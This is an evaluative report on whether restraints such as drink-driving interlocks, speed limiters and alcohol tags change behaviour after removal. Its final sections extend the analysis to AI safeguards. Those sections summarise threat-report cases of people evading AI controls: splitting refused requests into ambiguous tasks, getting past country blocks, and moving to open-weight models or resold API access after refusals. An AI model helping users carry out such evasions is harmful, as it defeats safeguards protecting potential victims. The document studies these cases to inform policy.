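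A more serious problem is how drivers were selected into the treated group. They had to complete therapy before the state would remove the interlock, and the study included only drivers whose interlock had been removed. Those who refused the order or quit after two sessions would have lost their licences and dropped out of the analysis. The comparison drivers were not screened for commitment in this way. The researchers call their study "intent to treat" because they had no records of what happened in therapy, but a full intention-to-treat analysis would have counted everyone who received an order. They don't report how many drivers failed to finish therapy. If many did, some of the 32% could reflect the persistence of those who remained.

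Voas and colleagues ran a statistical test for hidden differences between the groups and found no significant bias. But the test was too imprecise to be very reassuring, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 3.79, where 1 would mean no bias. The 239 other drivers with three or more violations might have made a closer comparison group, but the researchers excluded them because the records did not show whether the state had sent them an order to attend treatment.

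Even if the whole effect is real, therapy may not have caused it. Treated drivers also received an official notice, faced the loss of their licence, and had a counsellor deciding when the device could come off. Any of these could have made them more careful.

The researchers also overstate their evidence when they suggest that treatment worked much less well for young people. Drivers under 25 were five times as likely to reoffend as those aged 55 and over, but this comparison combined treated and untreated drivers. Young drivers can have a high risk of reoffending and still benefit from treatment as much as anyone else. Only 19 of the treated drivers were under 25, which is too few to show whether they benefited less.

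Treatment cost only about $300 a person. Voas and colleagues estimate that it prevented 13 crashes and saved a net $630,000, with a margin of error from a loss of $14,000 to a gain of nearly $1.5 million. They estimated the number of crashes by multiplying the estimated number of prevented arrests by Florida's usual ratio of alcohol-related crashes to arrests, rather than by counting actual crashes, so the saving is only as reliable as the 32%.

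The 640 drivers Florida treated were only 2.3% of the repeat offenders who had installed an interlock. The researchers suggest lower thresholds for treatment, such as six lockouts of any kind, which 14.5% of interlock users reached. It is unknown whether treatment would help the additional drivers as much, since they may have less serious drinking problems.

Few places connect the two systems this closely. For *Interlock Data Utilization*, NHTSA examined nine states with large numbers of interlocks and visited Florida and Colorado because they used the data systematically or unusually. Colorado offers a counselling course that grew out of a pilot in Texas between 2000 and 2003, in which counsellors went through each month's log with the driver and worked out how to avoid the next failure. The Dutch programme's individual feedback was similar. Some states make this kind of counselling impossible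 by requiring drivers to finish treatment before they install the device, or by restricting what interlock companies can share with counsellors.

A brief medical appointment adds much less. In New South Wales, 42% of surveyed participants who had received support from a GP called it helpful and 25% called it poor.

### Closer monitoring

An early study of closer supervision compared interlock users in two Alberta cities. Those in Calgary received extra information about the device and counselling on how to avoid lockouts, while those in Edmonton had the standard programme. After adjusting for earlier offences, background and reported drinking, Marques and colleagues found that the Calgary drivers were less likely to fail tests. But the cities also differ in nightlife, policing and public transport, which could have affected the results.

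The third Maryland trial avoided this problem by assigning drivers at random. It covered 2,168 repeat offenders in the state's interlock programme. Staff from a research company, Westat, monitored one group closely, while the Motor Vehicle Administration monitored the other in its usual way. Voas and colleagues describe the closer monitoring as combining supportive messages for good behaviour with extra penalties for breaking the rules.

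The researchers used the interlock logs to calculate violations per 1,000 engine starts, counting failed tests before starting, failed and refused retests, disconnections, and starts without a test. Drivers under closer monitoring had lower rates on every measure, but the differences were statistically significant only for failed tests before starting and for two overall scores.

The fall in failed first tests is the most informative of these results. It suggests that supervision changed what drivers did before they reached the car, so that they less often tried to start it after drinking. The fall in disconnections might show only that they had become afraid to tamper with the device.

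The trial measured compliance while the device was installed, and better compliance does not guarantee less reoffending after removal. Lockouts predict later offences when drivers receive ordinary supervision, probably because both reflect heavy drinking and poor planning. A monitor's letters may reduce lockouts without changing either of these, in which case the number of lockouts would become a less reliable predictor of later offences.

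Violations fell over time at similar rates in both groups. Closer monitoring lowered the level of violations but does not seem to have made drivers improve faster. This gives some reason for caution, because it is roughly what one would expect if drivers were learning anyway and supervision added pressure that would end with the programme.

The lasting effect in Maryland's two-year trial evidently did not require close supervision. Supervision could still be useful because it reduces violations during the restriction and might help drivers whom the device alone does not change. To find out, researchers would need to follow the drivers in a monitoring trial for several years after their interlocks are removed and compare convictions between the groups as originally assigned.

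### Earned removal

Under a fixed term, drivers come off the interlock on a set date, regardless of their logs. In the study by Vanlaar, McKiernan and Robertson, about one driver in five was still having lockouts in the last three months of a two-year term. Earned removal would keep those drivers on the device. A longer term might help them if conditioning explains the lasting effect, and even if they learned nothing more, the interlock would still block them from driving after drinking.

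The main attempt to test such laws is *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023), from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices. The report found that 33 states and Washington, D.C. had some form of earned removal. The researchers then compared four states, using records from 2016 to 2019. The table shows the share of interlock users with a new offence at any time after installation.

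| State | Earned-removal law | Reoffended after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Yes | 1.7% |
| Washington | Yes | 3.7% |
| Arkansas | No | 5.6% |
| Iowa | No | 6.0% |

The two states with earned removal had lower rates, but four states are too few to show that the law was responsible. Tennessee and Washington both have the law, yet their rates differ by 2.0 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.9-point gap between Washington and Arkansas, which doesn't have it. Differences in how often police make arrests, which kinds of offender courts order to use interlocks, or how complete the records are could explain the gap between Tennessee and Washington, and also the gap between either state and Arkansas. GHSA's researchers chose these states because they could supply data in time, and only about a third of the offenders had usable installation records.

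The measure also starts when the interlock is installed, so it combines offences committed while the device is fitted with offences after removal. Earned removal keeps some drivers on the device for longer, which would lower this figure even if nobody learned anything. Suppose an interlock cuts a driver's risk by two-thirds while it is fitted and has no effect afterwards. Over two years, a driver who has it for 18 months will have a quarter less total risk than one who has it for 12, a real benefit that comes entirely from suppression while the device is fitted.

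GHSA also used a broader measure that counted both drivers who had reoffended and those who had kept the device past their due date. Washington had the worst result, at 63.1%, and Tennessee the best, at 11.5%, with Arkansas and Iowa in between. This measure is a poor test of earned-removal laws, because those laws are meant to extend the term for drivers who fail. It also counts delays unrelated to violations. In Arkansas, which had no earned-removal law, 42% of drivers with a single offence kept the device past their due date, perhaps because they could not afford the removal or get an appointment.

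The same records show that 47% of single offenders in Washington had the interlock removed early. Either the state was not applying its rules to nearly half of these drivers, or the data on how long they were required to keep the device were wrong. GHSA's researchers consider those data unreliable and put more weight on reoffending. They call their study a first step and the relationship a correlation. Intoxalock, an interlock company that earns more when drivers keep the device longer, helped pay for the study.

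Comparisons between drivers within one state are also hard to interpret. The Florida first offenders whose terms the state extended reoffended at twice the rate of those who finished on time, but the state had extended their terms because they were failing. They might have done even worse without the extra months. Voas acknowledges this and concludes that nobody has yet demonstrated a practical benefit from extending the term. An AI provider that relaxed its limits for users with clean records would have the same difficulty showing that the policy had improved anyone's behaviour.

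A fair test would randomly assign drivers who did not stay clean in the final months either to an extension or to release on the original date. A state that is unwilling to release drivers it knows are failing could instead require three clean months of some drivers and six of others, then compare reoffending after removal.

### What each addition seems to teach

Treatment is the only one of these additions with direct evidence of less reoffending after removal, and the only one aimed at the drinking itself. Florida's drivers may have learned to drink less, or they may have learned something else, such as that the state would act on a bad log. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no treatment records and did not test the drivers for alcohol use. Blood tests at removal and a year later would help to distinguish the two.

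Monitoring seems to teach drivers that somebody is reading their test results, so they make fewer attempts to drive after drinking. That lesson no longer applies when the programme ends, because nobody is reading the results. Drivers may learn something more lasting if the monitor also helps them work out why they failed a test, as the counsellors in Calgary did.

What drivers learn from earned removal depends on how they get a clean log. Those who spend six months booking taxis and waiting until noon to drive have practised what the state wants them to do once the device is removed. Drivers can also get a clean log by parking the car for six months, but they don't get that practice, and the Alberta finding on declining car use suggests they may be a bad risk.

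## Speed limiters, alcohol tags and seat-belt locks

An interlock is only one part of a programme, so it is hard to tell what drivers learn from the device alone. The effect of speed limiters is easier to isolate. Researchers have lent them to ordinary drivers, later switched them off, and recorded how fast people drove before, during and after.

### Speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance finds the local speed limit from a digital map or by reading road signs. Some versions only warn the driver, while others limit the car's speed. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) analyses the driving of 79 people in trials in Leeds and Leicestershire, who each used a converted Skoda for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. When on, it stopped the car from accelerating past the speed limit and braked gently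 if necessary. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator.

The table shows the share of distance that drivers covered above the speed limit.

| Speed limit | Before | Limiter on | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |

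Speeding fell while the limiter was on and returned to about its old level within a month of it being turned off. No difference between the first month, before the limiter was on, and the last month, after it was off, was statistically significant. Using the first month in place of a control group, the carryover is about 1% on 30 mph roads and −5% on 70 mph roads.

The limiter's effect looks small in the table partly because it let the car drift a little over the limit on flat and downhill roads. It did more to curb very fast driving. On 70 mph roads, the speed below which drivers covered 85% of their distance fell from 78.0 to 73.7 mph with the limiter on, then rose to 76.9 mph once it was off. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) reports some signs that very high speeds on these roads stayed below their original level, but this difference could be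 due to chance.

The trials had no control group. Comparing the same people before and after was misleading in Alberta's interlock programme, but it is less of a problem here because no arrest or licence suspension came between the two periods. However, the season changed, and drivers who knew the car was recording them may have driven more carefully than usual in the first month, which would hide a real improvement. Four months is also short compared with the two years of Maryland's second interlock trial. The results are good evidence that a few months with a limiter have little lasting effect, but a longer period might have more.

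Other trials found much the same. NHTSA's review of speed assistance describes a trial in which 78 Maryland drivers with past speeding tickets cut the share of distance they drove while speeding by 22% when the car gave them alerts. Their speeding began to rise again within two weeks after the alerts ended. In a study of 85 teenage drivers, the only ones who sped less were those who got alerts and believed their parents would be told if they didn't slow down. That effect also disappeared when researchers turned the system off.

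A limiter may teach drivers less than an interlock because they can keep driving without having to watch their speed. Lai and colleagues observed that most drivers stopped relying on the speedometer and used the feel of the accelerator pedal to judge when they had reached the limit. In the Swedish city of Lund, researchers fitted 284 cars with a pedal that stiffened at the speed limit. Várhelyi, Hjälmdahl and colleagues (2002) report in *The effects of Large Scale use of active accelerator pedal* that four in ten drivers said the best thing about it was not having to keep the limit in mind. An interlock prevents the car from starting, so the driver has to find another way home and gets some practice at making other arrangements.

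In questionnaires in the British trials, drivers reported fewer errors and violations as the trial went on, and the numbers kept falling after the limiter was switched off. They also said they intended to speed less than they had at the start. But the cars' records show they were speeding about as much as before. This mismatch is a reason for caution about reports from interlock users in New South Wales that the device had helped them separate drinking from driving.

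### Alcohol tags

An alcohol tag is worn on the ankle and tests the wearer's sweat every 30 minutes. It sends the readings to the monitoring company through a base station, usually in the wearer's home. The tag cannot stop the wearer from drinking, so it is more like an interlock's data recorder than its lock. It discourages drinking because a violation can lead back to court or prison.

*Alcohol Monitoring on Licence* (Youle, Rolls and Foster, 2025) evaluated the alcohol tags that some people in England and Wales wear after leaving prison. Probation officers can require a tag for between one month and a year, and typically use it for people at high risk of causing serious harm. More than 90% of the wearers had reported problems with alcohol, but four in five never broke the conditions of the tag, and most of the others did so only once. Some wearers were allowed to drink within limits, so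 those who complied had not necessarily stopped drinking.

People often returned to prison even when they followed the alcohol tag's rules. In the impact analysis, 42% of tagged people were sent back during the tag order, very few of them for breaking its conditions. About two fewer in every 100 returned than among similar people released without a tag, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

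Returning to prison is a rough measure of crime, because probation officers can send people back for breaking other rules or for seeming more dangerous. The researchers could match people only on recorded characteristics. If officers chose people for tags because their drinking was worrying for reasons missing from the records, the comparison would understate the tag's benefit. The evaluation covers only the period of the tag order, and the Ministry of Justice has not yet reported what happens afterwards.

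Wearers disagreed about whether the tag helped. Some said it helped them stay sober, while others denied having a drinking problem. Probation officers said the readings led to more honest conversations about alcohol. Several wearers reported pain or injury from the tag, and some tags came off early as a result.

Courts in England and Wales can also impose alcohol orders as part of a community sentence. An abstinence order bans drinking for up to 120 days, and a tag can check compliance. A treatment order requires the offender to attend treatment for alcohol dependence for up to 36 months. In *Do court-imposed alcohol interventions reduce reoffending?*, Lightowlers (2024) studied both orders using linked court and probation records from 2014 to 2020. Outside cars, this study comes closest to comparing restraint with treatment.

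People given an abstinence order had a 24% to 33% lower risk of returning to a magistrates' court for a new offence than people sentenced for similar offences without one. People given a treatment order were more likely to return than their comparison group. About 78% of abstinence orders and 68% of treatment orders were completed successfully.

These results do not show that restraint works better than treatment, because courts give abstinence orders to offenders who are not dependent on alcohol and treatment orders to those who are. Dependent drinkers may be more likely to reoffend whatever the court does, which may make treatment look less effective than it is. Lightowlers also notes that the analysis could not account for factors such as housing. Florida's study of treatment for interlock users may make treatment look more effective than it is, because it counted only drivers who had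 completed treatment.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of abstinence orders came after they ended, because the published summary does not separate offences during an order from later ones. An order lasts at most four months, so anyone followed for a year or more spent most of that time without one.

A fairer test would compare people with similar drinking problems. Courts could not safely order dependent drinkers to stop drinking at once, but they could randomly assign some of those already in treatment to wear a tag. They could also offer counselling to a random selection of people on abstinence orders. Researchers could then follow everyone after the orders ended to measure what tags and counselling each add.

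### The seat-belt lock of 1974

The United States once required a starter lock in every new car, and drivers hated it so much that Congress abolished the rule about a year after the first cars went on sale. Cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. As the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains, the system also checked that they had sat down before buckling, so an owner could not defeat it by leaving the belt permanently buckled.

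NHTSA introduced the seat-belt lock without extensive study or pilot testing, and the National Academies could find only one NHTSA-funded study of it. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, carmakers had only about six months to prepare. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as a person and stop the car from starting. Carmakers included a bypass button for such faults, but it sometimes failed too.

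Many owners disabled the lock, in some cars just by unplugging it. Others could pay for help. In a letter kept by NHTSA, a man from New Jersey complained about a company offering new car owners ways round the lock. In its sales letter, the company called the lock inconvenient and sometimes unsafe, and claimed that a shoulder belt could injure a child in a crash.

In March 1974 NHTSA estimated that at most 60% of people in the new cars were wearing both lap and shoulder belts properly. The figure would have been close to 100% if everyone had left the seat-belt lock alone and kept the belt on. The agency expected more owners to learn to disable the lock over time.

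In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that banned NHTSA from requiring the seat-belt lock and allowed owners and dealers to remove it. When Senator Thomas Eagleton asked about the rules on disconnecting it, NHTSA replied that it had never issued any. Its rules for carmakers did not cover what owners did with the lock after buying the car.

The seat-belt lock inconvenienced everyone, including people who always wore a belt. Drivers with an ignition interlock may dislike the device just as much, but they have been convicted of an offence or have failed or refused a police test, and the alternative is usually a suspended licence.

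The backlash also blocked milder measures for decades. After the repeal, new cars needed only a warning light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds. Thirty years later, the 1974 law still prevented NHTSA from requiring more effective reminders, although the agency wanted carmakers to install them. At that time, the National Academies put belt use at 75% in the United States and 90% to 95% in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. Differences in belt laws and policing may explain much of this gap, but the 1974 law removed one way of closing it.

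### Restraints that never come off

Interlocks are eventually removed, so it matters whether their effect lasts. If every car had a permanent, reliable alcohol detector, drunk driving would fall even if drivers themselves did not change. But the detector would have to work well for millions of sober people, and the public would have to accept it.

In 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to set a standard for technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The agency took its first formal step in January 2024, when it asked for information and listed false positives (sober drivers flagged as impaired) among the unsolved problems. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the technology, NHTSA had neither formally proposed nor issued a rule by late October 2026.

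In its 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA warned that even a system for detecting impaired drivers that was right 99.9% of the time could make millions of mistakes a year, stopping some sober drivers and letting some impaired ones through. NHTSA knew of no technology that came close to the accuracy needed.

Errors matter more when a restraint applies to everybody. Suppose a detector is right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers. Suppose also that the driver is over the limit in one of every 500 starts among convicted drivers, and in one of every 2,500 among all drivers.

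| Per million starts | Convicted drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by drivers over the limit | 2,000 | 400 |
| Drunk drivers blocked | 1,998 | 400 |
| Sober drivers blocked | 998 | 1,000 |
| Share of blocked drivers who are sober | 33% | 71% |

The detector is equally accurate in both groups, and it blocks about the same number of sober people per million starts. But drunk drivers are rarer in the general population, so most of the people it blocks there are sober. The same arithmetic applies to filters on AI systems when few users intend harm.

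The tests used to certify alcohol interlocks are too lenient for a detector fitted to every car. A device that wrongly blocked one sober start in 20 would still have a 36% chance of passing NHTSA's 20 trials with alcohol-free breath. That error rate may be tolerable for convicted drivers, who can wait a few minutes and try again. If every car had such a device, a sober person driving to work and back would be blocked on the first try about once every two weeks on average.

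Mistakes could also be dangerous if the system acted while the car was moving. Fix reports that NHTSA has warned of "significant unintended consequences" if a car stops in a traffic lane.

Political opposition has started before there is a proposed standard. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reported that in July 2026 Scott Perry, a Republican congressman, was promoting a bill to repeal the requirement because of its cost and its effect on privacy. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, explained that some critics are wrong to fear that the government will be able to turn off any car remotely. But public support could still suffer if people believe the claim, particularly if their own car refuses to start when they are sober.

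The European Union took a more cautious approach in a 2019 law that required speed assistance in all new cars sold from 2024. The system switches on every time the car starts, but the driver can override it or turn it off. This lets drivers go faster in an emergency or when the car has misread a sign, but it also lets people speed if they want to.

In the British trials, drivers overrode the limiter for 16% of the distance they covered on 70 mph roads and 8% on 30 mph roads. Young drivers, men and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than others. Drivers also overrode it more often as they got used to the car. The European Transport Safety Council expects the EU rule to cut road deaths by 20% eventually, but the benefit could be smaller if overriding keeps rising.

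A limiter with no override would probably save more lives, if people accepted it. Katteler (2005), in *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation*, studied 120 Dutch drivers who used one for six weeks, and warned that such a system might get too little support because it restricts drivers. NHTSA's review cites a Swedish survey in which a majority of drivers would accept a limiter they could control, but only about half would accept one they could not.

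People who have driven with a limiter may still support making them compulsory. After the British trials, 62% of participants approved of fitting limiters to all new cars, and 56% approved of making every driver use one. However, these participants had volunteered and could override the device. In Lund, drivers' wish to switch off the pedal grew over time.

Faults were probably part of the reason. In Lund, 47% of drivers had to return the car to the workshop because the system had broken down. Drivers who had no technical problems did not find the pedal frustrating, and they found it more attractive than other drivers did. People who already disliked the system may have been quicker to report faults, but the seat-belt locks of 1974, which a bag of groceries on the seat could trigger, suggest that unreliability can itself reduce support.

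Carryover still matters while old and new cars share the road. Someone who has stopped watching the speedometer because their car limits its speed may borrow an older one with no limiter. In Lund, drivers said they also slowed down outside the area where the pedal was active, on roads with limits of up to 70 km/h, but not on faster roads. These reports may be unreliable, since the British drivers also thought they had improved when their cars' records showed otherwise.

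## How people get round restraints

People can respond to a restraint in four ways: refuse it, defeat it, use something unrestrained instead, or give up the misuse. A drink-driver ordered to fit an interlock might accept a long driving ban to avoid the device, get someone else to blow into it, borrow a car without one, or stop driving after drinking. Some drivers combine these, for example by refusing the interlock and then driving a relative's car during the ban.

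Researchers need different evidence for each response. Licensing records show who refused an interlock. Logs and cameras reveal many attempts to defeat one, but a driver who borrows a car without an interlock usually goes unnoticed unless the police stop it. No record shows that someone has given up drink-driving, so researchers have to infer it from the absence of offences.

### Why many drivers prefer a ban

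Take-up of interlocks ranges from almost nobody to about two-thirds of offenders, depending on the programme and on which offenders the figure covers.

| Programme | Offenders covered | Share taking an interlock |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, to 2019 | Those with an interlock order whose initial ban had ended | 69% |
| United States, to 2010 | Drink-driving offenders | Rarely above 20% |
| United States, around 2001 | Those offered an interlock or a suspension | Under 10% |
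| Alberta, 1990s | Eligible offenders | 8.9% |
| New Zealand, 2014 analysis | Eligible offenders in one year | 2% received an interlock sentence |

The New Zealand figure reflects the choices of judges as well as offenders, because the interlock was then an optional sentence. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice, 228 of 11,692 eligible offenders received the sentence, and only about half of those got the licence they needed to drive with the device. Even in Maryland's two-year trial, where the medical board had approved every driver for a new licence, only 56% of the interlock group had the device for the whole period.

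Cost is one reason to refuse an interlock. In New South Wales, a device costs A$2,200 to A$2,500 a year, so a two-year term comes to almost A$5,000. Transport for NSW found that 78% of surveyed participants had difficulty covering the costs, yet only 3% of people with interlock orders received hardship assistance. Nearly half of those surveyed did not know the assistance existed. Asked what had made it hard to start the programme, 39% named the cost, 21% the location of the installers and 14% the paperwork. These answers come from programme participants, and people who refused outright may have had other reasons. In an earlier trial in Queensland, courts referred 225 offenders in two years and only 15 installed a device. About 70% of those referred could not afford one.

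A driving ban has little effect on a driver who intends to ignore it. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that 50% to 75% of American drink-driving offenders admitted to driving while suspended. California had an estimated one million suspended drivers, and only 16% got their licences back when they became eligible. High insurance costs and fees partly explain this, but many drivers also seem to have worried little about being caught without a licence.

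For such a driver, the interlock is harsher than a ban, although the law offers it as the more lenient option. The interlock costs thousands of dollars and tests the driver at every start, whereas a ban has an effect only if the driver obeys it or is stopped by the police. Take-up in New South Wales fits this explanation. Offenders who were already banned when they offended, and so had shown they would drive anyway, were 15 percentage points less likely to start the programme.

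Other people may refuse because they can manage without a car. Offenders aged 55 and over were 20 percentage points less likely to start than those aged 18 to 24. Sharing a car can also make an interlock less attractive. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander offenders were 12 percentage points less likely to start than other Australians. Some Aboriginal participants said that one person's interlock affected everyone who relied on the same car, including to reach essential services. Cost may also matter, since Aboriginal participants were more likely to report difficulty paying.

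Refusing the device therefore has mixed effects on drink-driving. People who accept a ban instead have the same licensing record whether or not they stay off the road. Those who stay off the road are no danger, but those who keep driving have avoided the only device that would have stopped the car.

Governments can get more offenders to accept interlocks by making the alternative harsher. When the alternative was home confinement instead of a suspended licence, more American offenders accepted an interlock and fewer claimed to have no vehicle, which suggests that some had used the claim as an excuse.

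But no government can make an interlock fully compulsory. The Ministry of Justice points out that officials would have to force every offender to produce a vehicle, stop all tampering, and keep the offender out of every other car. Minnesota had little success with a penalty that depended on cooperation. From 1988 it expected repeat offenders to hand in their number plates, but fewer than 5% did. Reoffending fell significantly only after the state let arresting officers take the plates.

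### Another car is the usual way round

The New South Wales roads agency recorded 243 breaches of interlock rules from the start of the state's programme in February 2015 to 20 April 2020. In 199 cases (82%), the person was driving a car without the device. In another 29 (12%), the device was not working or someone had bypassed it, and in nine (4%), someone else gave the breath sample. The records do not show whose cars the 199 drivers were using, so some may have been driving their own cars with no interlock installed.

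Transport for NSW gives different percentages: 65% for driving without the device, 10% for disabling or bypassing it, 3% for using another person's breath, and about 20% unspecified. The unspecified breaches include missed maintenance and missed medical appointments. Without them, the shares become 83%, 13% and 4%, almost the same as in the roads agency's records, so the two breakdowns probably differ mainly in whether they include these administrative breaches.

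Only 4% of participants had a detected breach, but other breaches certainly went undetected. The chance of detection depends heavily on the method. The interlock company checks the camera images and the log at each service, so a driver who gets a friend to blow into the device leaves evidence. If he takes his partner's car instead, the breach is detected only if a police officer stops the car and checks his licence. Cars without an interlock may therefore account for more than 82% of all breaches, though a skilful bypass might also leave no trace in the log.

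The penalties for a detected breach were mild. Fewer than 1% of the breaches led to disqualification, so a driver thinking of borrowing a car risked little beyond the small chance of being stopped.

Arrest records give a better idea of how much drink-driving moved to other cars, because they cover every car a person drives. In the Community Guide review, arrests typically fell by about two-thirds while drivers had an interlock. They would hardly have fallen if all the blocked trips had moved. Taken at face value, this means that about a third of the expected drink-driving continued, either in another car or with a defeated interlock. The estimate assumes that the police are equally likely to catch a drunk driver in the interlock car and in another car. If they recognise an offender's own car, for instance, more trips could have moved than estimated.

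The results of a penalty in Ohio also suggest that people don't always replace a car they cannot use. From 1993 the state took repeat offenders' vehicles away for three to six months. Reoffending among suspended drivers fell by as much as 50% while the state held the vehicle, and was still about 20% lower for up to a year after the owner got it back. Some drivers surely borrowed another car, but finding one every time takes effort. The drop also confirms that many suspended drivers had been driving, since taking away an unused car would not have reduced reoffending.

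Some offences must be missing because drivers gave up drink-driving, at least for a while, which would also fit the decline in blocked starts over the months.

### Refusing and defeating AI controls

An AI user can refuse a control by not using the service that has it. Someone who doesn't want to show an identity document to enter a verified access tier can choose another product without risking a five-year ban from a court. Refusing a restraint in AI therefore often means using something unrestrained, whereas a driver who refuses an interlock still has to break the law to drive.

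Nobody can calculate a take-up rate for AI controls, since an AI provider has no list of the people who considered its service and went elsewhere because of the restrictions. Transport for NSW could calculate one for interlocks because a licensing agency has a list of everyone who was eligible.

This gap matters most for skilled attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the AI company Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's misuse data probably understate what they do. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has measured how many of these attackers make that choice.

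Other people stay on a restricted service and try to defeat its safeguards. The best public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe the misuse they have found and the accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests for malicious code the company's models refused. The developer then used ChatGPT for technical work that also had legitimate uses, and probably used the results for crime elsewhere. Much of the misuse in the report involves similarly ambiguous requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, which could come from a criminal or from anyone else.

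Some people get round controls on who can use a service. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, yet it banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean hackers. The company could not confirm who was behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a supposedly Israel-based think tank while disguising their own Russian origins.

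Defeated AI safeguards are harder to count than defeated interlocks, because when a filter misses a dangerous request, the exchange may be logged as an ordinary conversation. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by looking for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately. The published cases are still only the ones the company caught, so, like the breaches in New South Wales, they give a minimum count.

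### Other accounts, open models and human labour

A banned user can open another account, switch to another provider, or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People can run these models on their own computers, where no provider can filter their requests, read their logs or close their accounts.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes the clearest published case of displacement. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, after she had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, and the model refused. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user returned a few weeks later with a status report to update. The report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead,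 probably with Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI traced hashtags in the report to posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an online community for artists.

OpenAI learned of the displacement only because the user returned. If the company had closed the account straight after the refusal, or if the user had edited the report without help, its records would have contained nothing after the refusal, just as if the user had given up.

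The refusal may still have made the plan worse or slower to write. But this user had unusually good alternatives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a wider Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A lone amateur who met the same refusal might have had no other way to continue.

Mishcon de Reya's commentary gives some reason to think that amateurs matter, because Anthropic found evidence that AI had allowed attackers with little skill to work at the level of much more capable ones. A refusal or ban could stop those who cannot set up a model themselves. A single company's safeguards will stop fewer people as the alternatives become cheaper and easier to use.

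Alternatives seem to be getting cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, and was originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. Illegal API resellers sell access to a model's API, the connection through which other software uses it, without the provider's permission.

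Open-weight models and resold access let attackers avoid different controls. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids all of a provider's monitoring and filters, although the model may still have been trained to refuse some requests. An attacker who buys resold access may still face the provider's refusals and filters, but identity checks and bans apply to the reseller's accounts. Providers can find and close those accounts, but they cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

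The NCSC's statement does not prove displacement. Some of these attackers may have left a restricted service after a refusal or ban, but others may have chosen an open model from the start because it was cheap, or may be new to cybercrime. The agency also said the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attackers gained speed, scale, persistence and lower costs. If they could have carried out the same attacks more slowly by hand, an effective safeguard on every AI model would have reduced the number of attacks without ending them.

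People whom no provider has banned also commonly use several AI models. In its 2025 report, OpenAI describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and to research how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A company that later found the same people on DeepSeek might conclude that a ban from ChatGPT had driven them there, when they had been planning to use DeepSeek before the ban.

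Another operation, which OpenAI calls "Stop News" and considers likely to be Russian, returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. Its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that they apparently meant to make with other companies' models.

People may also get round a model's restraints by using human workers instead. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre and recruited local people. The recruits apparently did not know who was behind the centre, and they produced much of its published research without AI. OpenAI banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts, but this could not stop the centre from using its employees.

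AI was not always the most important part of an operation. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. An operator who keeps those accounts and writes the posts by hand may lose little when a company withdraws its model.

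### Why one provider cannot tell displacement from deterrence

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, each belonging to a different scammer who runs one scam a month. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Mostly deterrence | Mostly displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers who stop | 700 | 100 |
| Scammers who move to other models | 300 | 900 |
| Banned accounts still active | 0 | 0 |
| Scams still running each month | 300 | 900 |

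The ban cuts scams by 70% in one case and 10% in the other, but the provider's records are identical. More data from the same service would not help tell the cases apart, because they differ only in what happens elsewhere. If some scammers open new accounts that the provider fails to recognise, its records will also be misleading, since those scammers will appear as new users.

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. This figure counts enforcement actions and does not show how many of those networks stopped.

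Even the amount of harm before a ban is uncertain. OpenAI found a romance scam in Cambodia whose operators typed messages into ChatGPT that suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify those claims. Once it closed the accounts, it lost its main source of information about the scam.

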